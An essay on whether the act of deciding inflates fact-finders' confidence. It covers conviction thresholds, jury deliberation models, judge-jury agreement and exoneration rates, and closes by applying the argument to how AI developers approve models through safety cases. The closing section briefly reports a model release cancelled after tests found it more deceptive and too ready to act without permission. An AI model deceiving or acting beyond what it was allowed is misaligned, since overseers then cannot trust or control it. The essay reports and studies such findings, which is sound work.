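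If re-rating raises confidence, an early lead should make people more certain at the end mainly when they are free to revise their ratings. If an early lead makes them equally certain when their ratings are fixed, re-rating is a by-product. Fixed ratings might also lower confidence by reminding people how mixed the evidence is, so all participants, including those who can change their ratings, would need to see their earlier ones before deciding.

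## Is confidence too high or is the threshold too low?

A juror who convicts Hans when the evidence supports a probability of guilt of only 0.70 could have gone wrong in two ways. She may have become 97% sure, in which case her confidence is inflated but she has applied the standard honestly. Or she may have read the evidence correctly and convicted because she thought 0.70 was sure enough. The verdict is the same either way, so conviction rates alone can't show which error jurors are making. Simon's argument is about the first error, inflated confidence.

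The two faults can also combine. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.60 probability of guilt, coherence shifts raise the juror's estimate to 0.80, and she convicts at anything above 0.75. She would have acquitted either without the shifts or with a threshold of 0.95. To find out how much each fault matters, researchers need to know both how probable people think guilt is and how probable it must be for them to convict.

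### What people say the standard requires

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of about 0.91. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami et al., 2015) notes that some judges and mock jurors put the standard at around 0.90 or above.

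Judges don't all agree on how certain they must be to convict. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) describes a survey in which judges gave an average of about 90%. One judge said 50%, 14 said 80%, 56 said 90%, 31 said 95% and 21 said 100%. A judge who required 100% could hardly ever convict anyone, so those 21 were probably not describing the threshold they use in court.

Estimates for other people vary more. Engel cites a 1993 compilation with figures from 51% to 91%, and a later study with answers from 30% to 100%. Much of the variation in the compilation probably comes from its mixture of methods. Some researchers asked people directly what probability the standard requires, while others asked how bad each kind of error is and calculated the threshold from the answers. Scurich reports that direct questions typically produce figures above 90%, while the calculations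 produce figures closer to 50%, which means people rated the two errors as about equally bad. He suspects that people often give the answer they think is socially acceptable.

Some answers must reflect confusion, because anyone who applied a threshold of 30% would convict people she thought were probably innocent. Scurich cites a Michigan study in which only about a third of 600 eligible jurors understood that the standard does not require absolute certainty. In a Florida study, about a quarter of potential jurors thought they should convict when the evidence favoured both sides equally.

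### The thresholds people actually use

Scurich inferred people's thresholds from their verdicts instead. In his first study, 156 people recruited online read about a rape trial in eight steps. After each step, they estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty and said whether they would convict him. Scurich then fitted a logistic curve, in which the log odds of convicting are α + β*s*, where *s* is the estimate of guilt. He took the threshold to be *s* = −α/β, the point at which a participant is equally likely to convict or acquit.

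The threshold started at 89%, fell to 71% during the prosecution's evidence, and ended at 79% after the defence's. In a second study, 113 other people read the same case with a DNA match added. Their threshold started at 84%, fell to 60% and ended at 66%.

Scurich argues that people move their threshold away from the evidence to avoid close calls, but imprecise answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone convicts at a fixed threshold of 70% but reports their belief in guilt imprecisely. If the average belief is 50%, someone who reports 75% is more likely to have overstated a belief of 70% than to have understated one of 80%, because beliefs closer to the average are more common. The inferred threshold will therefore be above 70%. If the average belief is 85%, the inferred threshold will be below 70% for the same reason.

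A fixed threshold of about 71% would reproduce the final figures in both studies if beliefs and errors followed bell curves and about 70% of the variation in reported numbers reflected real differences in belief. This isn't strong evidence for a fixed threshold, because both the 71% and the 70% can be adjusted and there are only two results to match. On either account, people convicted at well below 90%.

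Buisman (2024), in *Definite Convictions*, cites a study by Svein Magnussen and colleagues in which laypeople who had received no instruction on the standard of proof were comfortable convicting at 68% certainty. He contrasts this with the 90% average from surveys of judges. But the laypeople's figure comes from how they voted and the judges' from what they said, so the difference doesn't show that judges are stricter. The Swiss judges Schweizer studied named a much higher threshold than the one they used.

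People seem to require more than a belief that the defendant is probably guilty. In an experiment in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), some mock jurors read that an examiner had linked a gun to a crime scene. Of these jurors, those who declined to convict the defendant still put the probability that he had committed the crime at 60% on average.

Schweizer's experiment with the stolen-cash case gives some idea of how the two faults combine. Of the 61 participants who convicted Hans, only 11 put the probability of his guilt at or above the level they personally thought a conviction should require. The other 50 convicted him even though their own estimates fell short of that level, so inflated confidence can't fully explain their verdicts. But most of the 61 gave estimates that met the lower threshold that participants, on average, took the German court's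 definition to require, so they may have believed they were following the law.

People can also be less confident than the evidence warrants. In Scurich's second study, a technician testified that a DNA match like the defendant's would occur by chance in about one in 200 million Hispanics. Participants' average estimate of the probability of guilt rose from 27% to 85%. Even if the laboratory declared a false match once in every 1,000 tests, the evidence would multiply the odds of guilt by about 1,000, raising the probability from 27% to 99.7%. Participants convicted in 78% of cases at that point, so their low threshold made up for their underconfidence. Raising the threshold without correcting the underconfidence would have made their verdicts worse.

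### Changing the threshold by instruction

Numerical instructions change verdicts. In a study reported by Pi and colleagues, Kagehiro and Stanton gave mock jurors the same facts with either the usual legal wording or a required probability. The table shows how often the jurors decided for the plaintiff or prosecution.

| Instruction | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
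|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wording | 31% | 38% | 43% |
| Required probability | 66% | 52% | 31% |

When the standards of proof were stated as numbers, the strictest standard led to the fewest convictions, as the law intends. Using numbers also more than doubled verdicts for the plaintiff under the preponderance standard. The legal wording had therefore failed to convey how the standards differ, in addition to making people too lenient.

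It isn't clear whether a court could add a number to the usual wording. Pi and colleagues report that the combination failed in one of Kagehiro and Stanton's experiments, perhaps because the legal definition came first. But Kagehiro (1990) reviewed this research in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* and reported that combined definitions had their intended effect.

An instruction can also lower the threshold. *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* describes a replication in which jurors instructed to search for the truth rather than for doubt were nearly twice as likely to believe they could convict despite a reasonable doubt. The researchers asked about this after the verdict, so some jurors may have been justifying a conviction. But the answers suggest that the wording changed what jurors thought the law allowed, not just how they saw the evidence.

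American courts mostly refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts *McCullough v. State* (1983), in which a Nevada trial judge placed reasonable doubt at seven and a half on a scale from zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision, calling the concept "inherently qualitative" and warning that numbers might lower the prosecution's burden. That is a good objection to seven and a half, but a figure of 95% would be higher than the thresholds Scurich inferred. The law professor Laurence Tribe objected instead that any figure short of certainty openly accepts some risk that an innocent person will lose their liberty. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit goes further. According to Buisman, its decision in *United States v. Alt* (2023) prohibits judges and lawyers from defining reasonable doubt to jurors at all.

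Pi and colleagues argue that a court could correct a predictable bias by giving jurors a number. If jurors always applied a threshold nine tenths as high as the one they heard, a court that wanted 80% could tell them to require about 89%. This correction fails for stricter standards, because a court that wanted 95% would have to tell jurors to be more than 105% sure. Correcting the odds instead of the percentage avoids this problem, because odds have no upper limit.

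### When a higher threshold would work

Suppose coherence shifts double the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as squaring the odds. A case that supports odds of guilt of 3 to 1 then feels like 9 to 1. In terms of probabilities:

| What the evidence supports | The fact-finder's confidence in guilt |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 |

If inflated confidence squares the odds that the evidence supports, the fact-finder reaches a threshold of 0.95, or 19 to 1, when the evidence supports only about 4.4 to 1 (√19), a probability of 0.81. To restore the intended rule, the court would have to demand odds of 361 to 1 (19²), a probability of 0.997.

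This correction works because a stronger case always leaves her more confident than a weaker one. Her discrimination is therefore perfect, even though she is poorly calibrated, with too much confidence whenever the evidence favours guilt. A court that knew the size of the inflation could convict exactly the right defendants by choosing a suitable threshold. But in practice she would have to tell a confidence of 0.99 from one of 0.997, and Laudan doubted that most jurors could tell 0.85 from 0.95.

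The correction fails if an early leaning can push a balanced case to either extreme. Imagine 200 defendants. The evidence against 100 of them is strong and supports a 0.98 probability of guilt, so 98 are guilty. The evidence against the other 100 is balanced, so 50 are guilty. Fact-finders lean towards guilt in all the strong cases and in half the balanced ones, regardless of who is guilty. Whenever they lean towards guilt, they end up 99% sure.

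With any threshold up to 0.99, fact-finders convict 150 people, of whom 27 are innocent (2 in the strong cases and 25 in the balanced ones). With any higher threshold, they acquit everyone, including 148 guilty people. No threshold leads them to convict in the strong cases and acquit in the balanced ones, because they are equally confident in both. If a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, acquitting everyone would do less harm than convicting the 150, but it would amount to abolishing the trial.

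Pi and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that isn't systematic would be harder to correct, but add that it is less clear why such a bias would be a serious problem. That seems wrong here, because letting an equal number of guilty people go free does not help the 25 innocent people convicted in the balanced cases.

### Which pattern the experiments fit

The Jason Wells experiment offers evidence for both patterns. The average estimate of guilt was higher with the certain eyewitness than with the uncertain one, so people's confidence partly tracked the strength of the case. But people who read the same version disagreed widely. If the estimates followed bell curves, a random reader of the stronger version would give a higher estimate than a random reader of the weaker version only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

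On the same rough assumption, a threshold of 60% would produce conviction rates of 41% in the weaker version and 59% in the stronger one, fairly close to the actual rates. Raising the threshold to 95% would cut them to about 7% and 18%, if people's estimates stayed the same. This would prevent most convictions in the stronger version as well as the weaker one.

Some people seem to become sure very early. In Scurich's first study, 12% of participants would already have convicted after the first step. They knew only that the defendant worked in the area, broadly fitted the victim's description and had seemed shaken when detectives interviewed him. The inferred threshold at that stage was 89%, so many of those who would have convicted probably thought guilt very likely, and most of them would still have convicted under a threshold of 80%.

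Other results also fit the early-leaning pattern better than uniform inflation. Students split almost evenly on the Quest case, yet most were fairly confident in the side they chose. When Glöckner and Engel altered the stated probabilities, participants' estimates of guilt changed as little as their verdicts. If a difference in the evidence doesn't change the estimates, no threshold applied to them can make verdicts depend on that difference.

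However, an early leaning doesn't have to decide the outcome. Engel and colleagues point out that the search for coherence could give the first evidence a lasting advantage or give the last evidence the most influence. Engel also reports that participants at Erfurt were most confident when they thought the case was clear. They were all judging the same case, so their confidence reflected how clear it seemed to them, which may have had little to do with the evidence. If they had been judging different cases, the same pattern would be expected of people who can tell clear cases from unclear ones.

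For close cases, the results fit the early-leaning pattern better, although averages still change with the evidence when the difference is easy to grasp. A higher threshold would probably prevent some convictions in weak cases without reliably distinguishing those cases from stronger ones.

These experiments can't show how much of the disagreement comes from accidents within a case, because participants usually judged only one case. Some people may be more inclined to convict than others. If each person still ranked cases correctly, a court could in theory give everyone a personal threshold, though no single threshold would suit them all. Professions may differ in this way too. Engel cites research in which professional judges were only slightly better than laypeople at assessing an eyewitness's credibility, but much more confident.

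### The cost in guilty people acquitted

Even if inflation preserves the ranking of cases by strength of evidence, a higher threshold frees guilty people. If the court raises its threshold from 0.95 to 0.997 to correct for the doubled log-odds, it additionally acquits defendants for whom the evidence supports a probability of guilt between 0.81 and 0.95. If the average in that group is 0.88, then 88 of every 100 additional acquittals are of guilty people and 12 are of innocent people. The court therefore frees about seven guilty people for each innocent person it spares.

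Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. It is worthwhile at Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, and more clearly so at the twenty to one that the fifteenth-century judge John Fortescue preferred. At the five to one that the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale proposed, it does more harm than good.

A threshold of 0.997 does much more harm if the court has misjudged the problem and fact-finders' confidence is not inflated. The court then acquits people against whom the evidence really does support a probability of guilt of 0.95 or more. With an average probability of 0.98 in that group, it frees 49 guilty people for each innocent person. In Scurich's DNA case, the average estimate of guilt at the end of the trial was only 80%, so even a threshold of 0.95 could have led many participants to acquit despite a very strong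 match.

Engel compares the court's problem to a statistician's. If she applies a stricter test for accepting a result, she misses more real effects unless she collects more data. Similarly, a stricter standard of proof requires more work from the prosecution. In Hans's case, the police might trace the white car or question his sister-in-law. New evidence could make the case clearer, which a higher threshold alone cannot do. But if no more evidence exists, or finding more costs too much, a stricter standard means more guilty people go free.

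## Do juries and real trials remove the effect?

Most of the experiments on coherence shifts tested people who read and decided a short case alone. In a serious American criminal trial, twelve jurors who have heard the witnesses in person must normally all agree to convict. Prospective jurors re-rate evidence with the same slant as students, according to an American Psychological Association summary of research by Carlson and Russo. But requiring twelve people to agree might filter out errors that each of them would make alone.

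### What unanimity protects against

Suppose the evidence against Hans doesn't justify a conviction, but each juror has an even chance of wrongly becoming satisfied of his guilt. If the jurors' errors are independent, all twelve will be satisfied with probability 0.5¹², or once in 4,096 trials. So when early leanings differ between jurors, a unanimity rule blocks almost every such wrongful conviction at the first vote.

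The jurors' errors may not be independent, because all twelve hear the same opening speech and the same witnesses in the same order. If something about the trial gives each juror a 90% chance of being wrongly satisfied, all twelve will be satisfied in 28% of such trials. If one accident, such as which side went first, decides which way every juror leans, twelve jurors protect against the error no better than one.

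A divided first vote also doesn't end the trial, because the jurors then try to persuade each other. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, models this as a series of rounds in which one juror on each side is wavering. Each of the two opts for guilt with probability

¼ + (*k* − 1)/(2*n*),

where *n* is the size of the jury and *k* is the number of jurors currently in favour of guilt. Half the weight goes to the juror's own indecision, which is an even chance, and half to the relative size of the guilty side, not counting its own waverer. If both jurors opt for guilt, that side gains a member. If both opt for acquittal, it loses one. Otherwise nothing changes, and the rounds continue until everyone agrees. A jury of twelve that starts at 6–6 convicts 28% of the time, one that starts at 7–5 for guilt convicts 50% of the time, and one that starts at 9–3 convicts 88% of the time.

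Combining these figures with the first votes that randomly chosen juries would produce gives the following results:

| Potential jurors who lean towards guilt | All twelve for guilt at the first vote | Conviction after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | almost never | 7% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 34% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 73% |
| 90% | 28% | 97% |

When potential jurors are evenly divided, the jury convicts in about a third of trials. That is much closer to a single juror's 50% chance of voting guilty than to the one in 4,096 chance that twelve such jurors would all vote guilty independently. When 70% or more lean towards guilt, the jury is slightly more likely to convict than a juror picked at random. In this model, deliberation mostly amplifies the majority view, whether or not it is right.

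Edwards represents the burden of proof by leaving the waverer out of the guilty side's strength, and this accounts for the entire fall from 50% to 34%. Without that adjustment, the same rule would apply to both sides, and an evenly divided pool would produce convictions half the time.

The model also leaves out juries that never agree. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, put these at about 6% of criminal juries. Edwards cites 17 twelve-person juries that began with a 10–2 vote for conviction. Eleven convicted, six hung and none acquitted. Two determined jurors can therefore prevent a conviction, although the prosecutor may then retry the defendant.

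### What deliberation changes

Edwards checked his model against 29 studies covering 2,303 real and mock juries that reached a verdict. The first vote alone was enough to classify 88.6% of the verdicts correctly, while always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57% of the time. Juries usually take this vote 20 to 45 minutes into their deliberations, before they have discussed the trial in any depth. If coherence shifts have produced a large majority for guilt by then, discussion will seldom reverse it. But some of the correlation between first vote and verdict must come from the evidence, since a strong case both creates a large majority and gives that majority better arguments.

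Evenly divided juries tend to acquit. In Edwards's data, a jury that starts with an even split has about a 27% chance of convicting. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, tested why by forming groups of four, with two members favouring conviction and two favouring acquittal. Groups given the reasonable-doubt instruction leaned towards acquittal, while groups given the preponderance instruction leaned towards each verdict equally often. Participants who worked alone, writing down arguments for both verdicts instead of deliberating, did not become more lenient.

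This is good news for the standard of proof, because the stricter instruction seems to give someone arguing for acquittal an advantage that she lacks in a civil case. She needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, while someone arguing for guilt has to remove every such doubt. The result for people who worked alone also suggests that listing the arguments on both sides is no substitute for having to answer another person.

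It is less certain whether real juries behave the same way. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, studied 79 criminal trials in Indiana and found no sign of leniency, and a few other field studies found either none or a tilt towards conviction. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that the coding of the votes may have biased these studies. Devine and colleagues had counted undecided jurors as votes for acquittal. If six jurors favoured guilt, two favoured acquittal and four were undecided, that coding would record a 6–6 split, although three times as many jurors favoured guilt as acquittal. If the jury then convicted, it would look as though an evenly divided jury had chosen guilt. Edwards split the undecided votes between the two sides where he could, so his 27% depends partly on accepting Kerr and MacCoun's argument.

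Deliberation can also correct mistakes. *A Jury of One* mentions that jurors debate different understandings of the evidence and correct each other. For example, if one juror has forgotten that Silvia saw Hans in different clothes, another may remind them. This works best for errors that only some jurors have made.

Discussion could also make jurors more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose that each juror has a 60% chance of being right, that their errors are independent, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. Each vote for guilt then multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, and each vote for acquittal divides them by 1.5. A 9–3 majority for guilt justifies odds of about 11 to 1, a probability of 0.92. But if all the jurors in the majority based their view on the same early witness, their agreement is little more evidence of guilt than one juror's opinion,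 which justifies a probability of only 0.60. A juror who finds eight others on her side will feel reassured in either case and can't easily tell which one she is in. Records of votes and verdicts can't show how often this happens, because they don't include how confident the jurors were or whether the defendant was actually guilty.

The timing of discussion may also matter. Courts have traditionally told jurors not to discuss the evidence until the trial is over. According to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung found that earlier discussion can systematically bias verdicts. One possible reason is that jurors who talk halfway through a trial start to agree before they have heard the other side, and so lose the independence that makes twelve jurors more reliable than one.

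### Judges and juries at the same trial

Researchers rarely know the right verdict in a real trial, but they can compare the judge's verdict with the jury's, since both saw the same evidence. In the 1950s, Kalven and Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) repeated the exercise with 318 trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington and the county that includes Phoenix. Both studies counted half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

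| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 75% to 78% of trials, but Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that they would have agreed in 62% by chance because both convict so often. He also cites an analysis of some of the older cases, which found that the two agreed in 91% of the trials the judge considered clear but only 59% of those the judge considered close. The verdict in a close case therefore depends a good deal on who decides it. We would expect this if early leanings settle close cases, but also if sensible people weigh the same evidence differently.

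Eisenberg and colleagues think juries acquit more often because they require stronger evidence than judges do. PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?* raises another possibility, that the difference arises because a judge decides alone and a jury decides as a group. In Edwards's model, judges and jurors have the same threshold and the same confidence. If half of all judges and half of all jurors would convict on the same evidence, judges sitting alone convict in 50% of such cases and juries in 34%.

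The judges and jurors in the newer study also rated the strength of the evidence, and each group's verdicts fitted its own ratings better than the other group's. In 29 trials the jurors, on average, rated the case for conviction as weak. The juries convicted in five of those trials, whereas the judges would have convicted in 12. In 26 trials the judge rated the case as weak. The judges would have convicted in seven of those, and the juries convicted in 12. Coherence shifts would produce this pattern, especially as the jurors gave their ratings after the verdict. An honest difference of opinion would also produce it, because anyone who finds the evidence weak is more likely to acquit. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need ratings from before the jurors began to lean either way.

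### From agreement to accuracy

Spencer, a statistician, used the rate of agreement to estimate how often juries are right. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Excluding hung juries, judges and juries agreed in 77% of the newer trials, which gives a *p* of 0.87, and in 80% of the older trials, which gives 0.89. If judges are at least as accurate as juries and the two tend to make the same mistakes, both of which are plausible, then at least one verdict in eight or nine was wrong. Shared mistakes count as agreement, so they make juries look more accurate than they are.

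This limits what the estimate can show about coherence shifts. The estimated accuracy falls if the order of the evidence misleads only one fact-finder, because the two then disagree, but it rises if the order misleads both. The method therefore misses errors that both fact-finders share, which are the errors a unanimous jury protects against least.

Spencer also fitted a more detailed model to the newer trials, using the ratings of the evidence. He estimated that 28% of the defendants were not guilty, and that juries convicted about 25% of these defendants and acquitted about 14% of the guilty ones. By these estimates, about 10% of the people convicted were not guilty, or 8% under a less restrictive version of the model. The estimates come from 290 trials that don't represent American courts in general. Spencer acknowledges that his model ignores evidence that is strong but misleading. Coherence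 shifts may also have already changed the jurors' ratings that the model relies on.

The share of convictions that are wrong also depends on which cases reach trial. If juries made errors at the same rates but 90% of the defendants brought to trial were guilty, only about 3% of those convicted would be innocent. A low rate of wrongful convictions can therefore be due as much to prosecutors' choice of cases as to careful jurors.

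### Exonerations and their causes

Exonerations provide a more direct check, but most convictions are never re-examined. About 95% of American felony convictions follow a guilty plea, in a hearing where nobody presents evidence. Death sentences are an exception, because lawyers and courts review them repeatedly. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) followed 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. Courts had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. Most of the others had either left death row or not been there long, and the exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of its earlier level after people left. Allowing for this, Gross and colleagues estimate that at least 4.1% would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution indefinitely. They dismiss Justice Antonin Scalia's figure of 0.027% for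 all felonies because it divides the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by every felony conviction, including those that nobody has re-examined.

A rate of about 4% doesn't show that jurors were too confident. If the evidence against 100 convicted people supported an average probability of guilt of 0.96, four would be innocent even if every juror had weighed it perfectly. Or the evidence might support a probability of 0.99 in 90 cases and only 0.70 in the other ten. About four of the 100 would still be innocent, three of them in the ten weak cases. Jurors could have convicted in those ten because their confidence was inflated or because their threshold was low, and the exoneration rate would be the same.

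False evidence can also mislead a jury that reasons perfectly. If the technician picked out the wrong man and a laboratory error then seemed to confirm the identification, the jurors could be 99% sure of Hans's guilt and still convict an innocent man. An exoneration shows that the verdict was wrong, but not how strong the case looked at trial or how sure the jurors were. Researchers would need to know both to say how many wrongful convictions inflated confidence has caused.

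## Does the argument apply to people who approve AI systems?

A company that builds a powerful AI system must decide whether it is safe enough to release, and sometimes whether it is safe enough to keep training. The evidence is often mixed, as in a contested trial, and a wrong approval could do much more harm than a delay. Simon's argument applies to these decisions if people approve a system once they feel confident enough, and if reaching the decision inflates their confidence without their noticing.

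### What developers require before they go ahead

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting these rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

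OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines don't cover deployment. They include a record of dissenting views, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to the blogger thezvi's summary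 in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release. The company accepts that its new requirements slow releases but believes they give it "greater confidence to safely move forward".

These rules only partly resemble the legal standards. "Firmly convinced" describes a juror's state of mind, whereas "sufficiently minimized" describes the risk. But unless a measurement settles whether the risk is sufficiently minimized, an executive has to ask whether the evidence satisfies him, so at least some approvals depend on how confident somebody is.

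### How reviewers assess confidence in a safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Under this method, a safety case divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. In their invented example, one claim is that the developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. It is supported by three smaller claims about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency shutdown procedure. A successful test of the procedure supports the third.

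Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are doubts about the argument. A defeater may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim. In the example, staff might not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure, so a successful rehearsal would be weak evidence of what they would do in a real attack. The developer tries to resolve each defeater, records the doubts that remain, and decides whether they are acceptable.

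Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method, want this process to continue until "we are confident no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". This standard is very close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it has the same weakness. The reviewer judges whether a doubt is credible at the end, when a coherence shift may already have made it seem minor.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to express confidence as a number. They took a fragment of the argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each part, so an overall confidence of 95% requires 0.95^(1/7), or 99.3%, in each. A second method adds up the doubts and gives the same answer, since a total doubt of 5% allows about 0.7% for each part.

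Small errors therefore matter a great deal. If the evidence supports 97% confidence in each of the seven parts, the overall figure is only 81%. A reviewer who feels 99.3% sure of each part, little more than two percentage points higher, will put it at 95%. A complete safety case has many more than seven parts, which makes the requirement stricter, although it is less strict where several independent lines of evidence support the same claim.

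Few practitioners trust such numbers. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 interviewees had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only one had a positive opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the figures only to compare different versions of an argument. Final approval is therefore still likely to depend on an overall impression.

Assurance 2.0 includes a useful check on evidence that merely confirms what a reviewer already believed. It compares her confidence in a claim before and after she sees the evidence. If she was 94% sure that a model was harmless and a test makes her 95% sure, the test has contributed only one percentage point. The method also gives more weight to a second test if its result would have been surprising had the claim been false. Ten variations on one test add little if the other nine results could have been predicted from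 the first, even though they may feel like ten confirmations.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation

Long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI system, safety engineers worried that safety cases encourage their writers to confirm that a system is safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson and the Nimrod Review, a 2009 British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft, both made this criticism. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in approving a conclusion.

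Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk the same failure, because most work on AI safety cases starts once the system exists. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their main argument is that they made careful choices throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues would begin a safety case at the start of development, so that the hazards it identified could change how the developer trained the model.

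Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical. He believes that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" (it makes people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks, from the start of the project until the system is retired.

Supporters of safety cases also want authors to face opposition. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. OpenAI's guidelines call for "pre-mortems", in which people imagine a project has failed and explain why. Some AI researchers also want reviewers to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. That would make the review more like a trial, but Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined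 risk cases and rejected them.

A written list of doubts should help with errors of memory. Participants in the Quest experiments misremembered their earlier ratings as closer to their verdict, but a reviewer with a list can check what worried her six months ago. She may still misjudge whether the worry has been answered. For example, she might at first see the risk that staff will ignore the shutdown procedure as a serious problem. Once the rest of the case looks strong, she might decide that one more successful rehearsal solves it. It would be safer for whoever writes the list to record at the outset what evidence would resolve each doubt, and for somebody else to decide whether that evidence has arrived.

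### Bias that remains after the role ends

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested whether people who argue for one side can afterwards judge the case neutrally. They assigned 149 students in Bonn to be interns for either the prosecution or the defence in the stolen-cash case. Each student read the evidence and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. That ended the role. The experimenters then offered €5 to anyone who correctly predicted how real judges had decided the case. (Three of four judges at a court in Oldenburg had said they would convict.)

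Although only accurate predictions now earned money, 64% of the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's. The prosecution's interns put the probability of guilt at 66% on average, and the defence's at 50%. In a second experiment, with 92 students and a bonus of €100, 56% of the prosecution's interns and 40% of the defence's predicted a conviction. Engel and Glöckner present this bonus as a strong incentive, but they paid it in only one case out of ten, so a correct prediction was worth €10 on average.

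The difference in predictions is not strong evidence by itself. Engel and Glöckner used one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction, and the second result still narrowly missed the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). But the gaps in the two experiments were similar in size, and the 16-point gap in estimated guilt in the first is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show whether one role caused the bias or both did.

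The students mainly marked down the evidence against their own side. In the first experiment, on a scale from −500 to +500, the prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of the exculpatory evidence by 125 points, and the defence's interns lowered their ratings of the incriminating evidence by 55. Neither group changed its view of the evidence for its own side much. Once Engel and Glöckner took this re-rating into account, the students' role no longer predicted their answer. Differences in which evidence the students looked up did not explain the effect. But the students gave their final ratings after making their predictions, so they may have adjusted some ratings to match.

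Students who took longer than average to make their prediction showed no clear bias in either experiment. Engel and Glöckner couldn't tell whether extra thought had corrected the bias or whether unbiased students had found the question harder.

A third experiment came closest to a developer's situation, because the students stayed in their role and learned that an accurate prediction would help their own side in a plea bargain. With only 29 students, the nine-point gap in predicted convictions means little. The settlement offers differed far more. The prosecution's interns demanded an average fine of 70 days' income, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the defence's interns offered an average of 18. Some students may have been bargaining hard, even though the instructions gave them no reason to exaggerate.

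### Developers who assess their own systems

People who help assess a model they built are in some ways more exposed to this bias than the interns were. They have worked on the model for months and still have a stake in it when they judge it. They also usually begin with a conclusion they would like to reach, which makes them more like advocates than jurors. If they re-rate evidence as the interns did, the main danger is that they will dismiss signs of trouble, not that they will exaggerate good test results.

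David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in 2026, described a culture of "extreme confidence" at the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. His account is informative about that culture, but it doesn't show whether anyone was more confident than the evidence justified.

Developers sometimes reject their own models. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission, as thezvi recounts. Evidently, developers who want to release a model can still be persuaded by evidence against it. But Simon's argument is mainly about mixed evidence, and these test results seem to have been clearly unfavorable.

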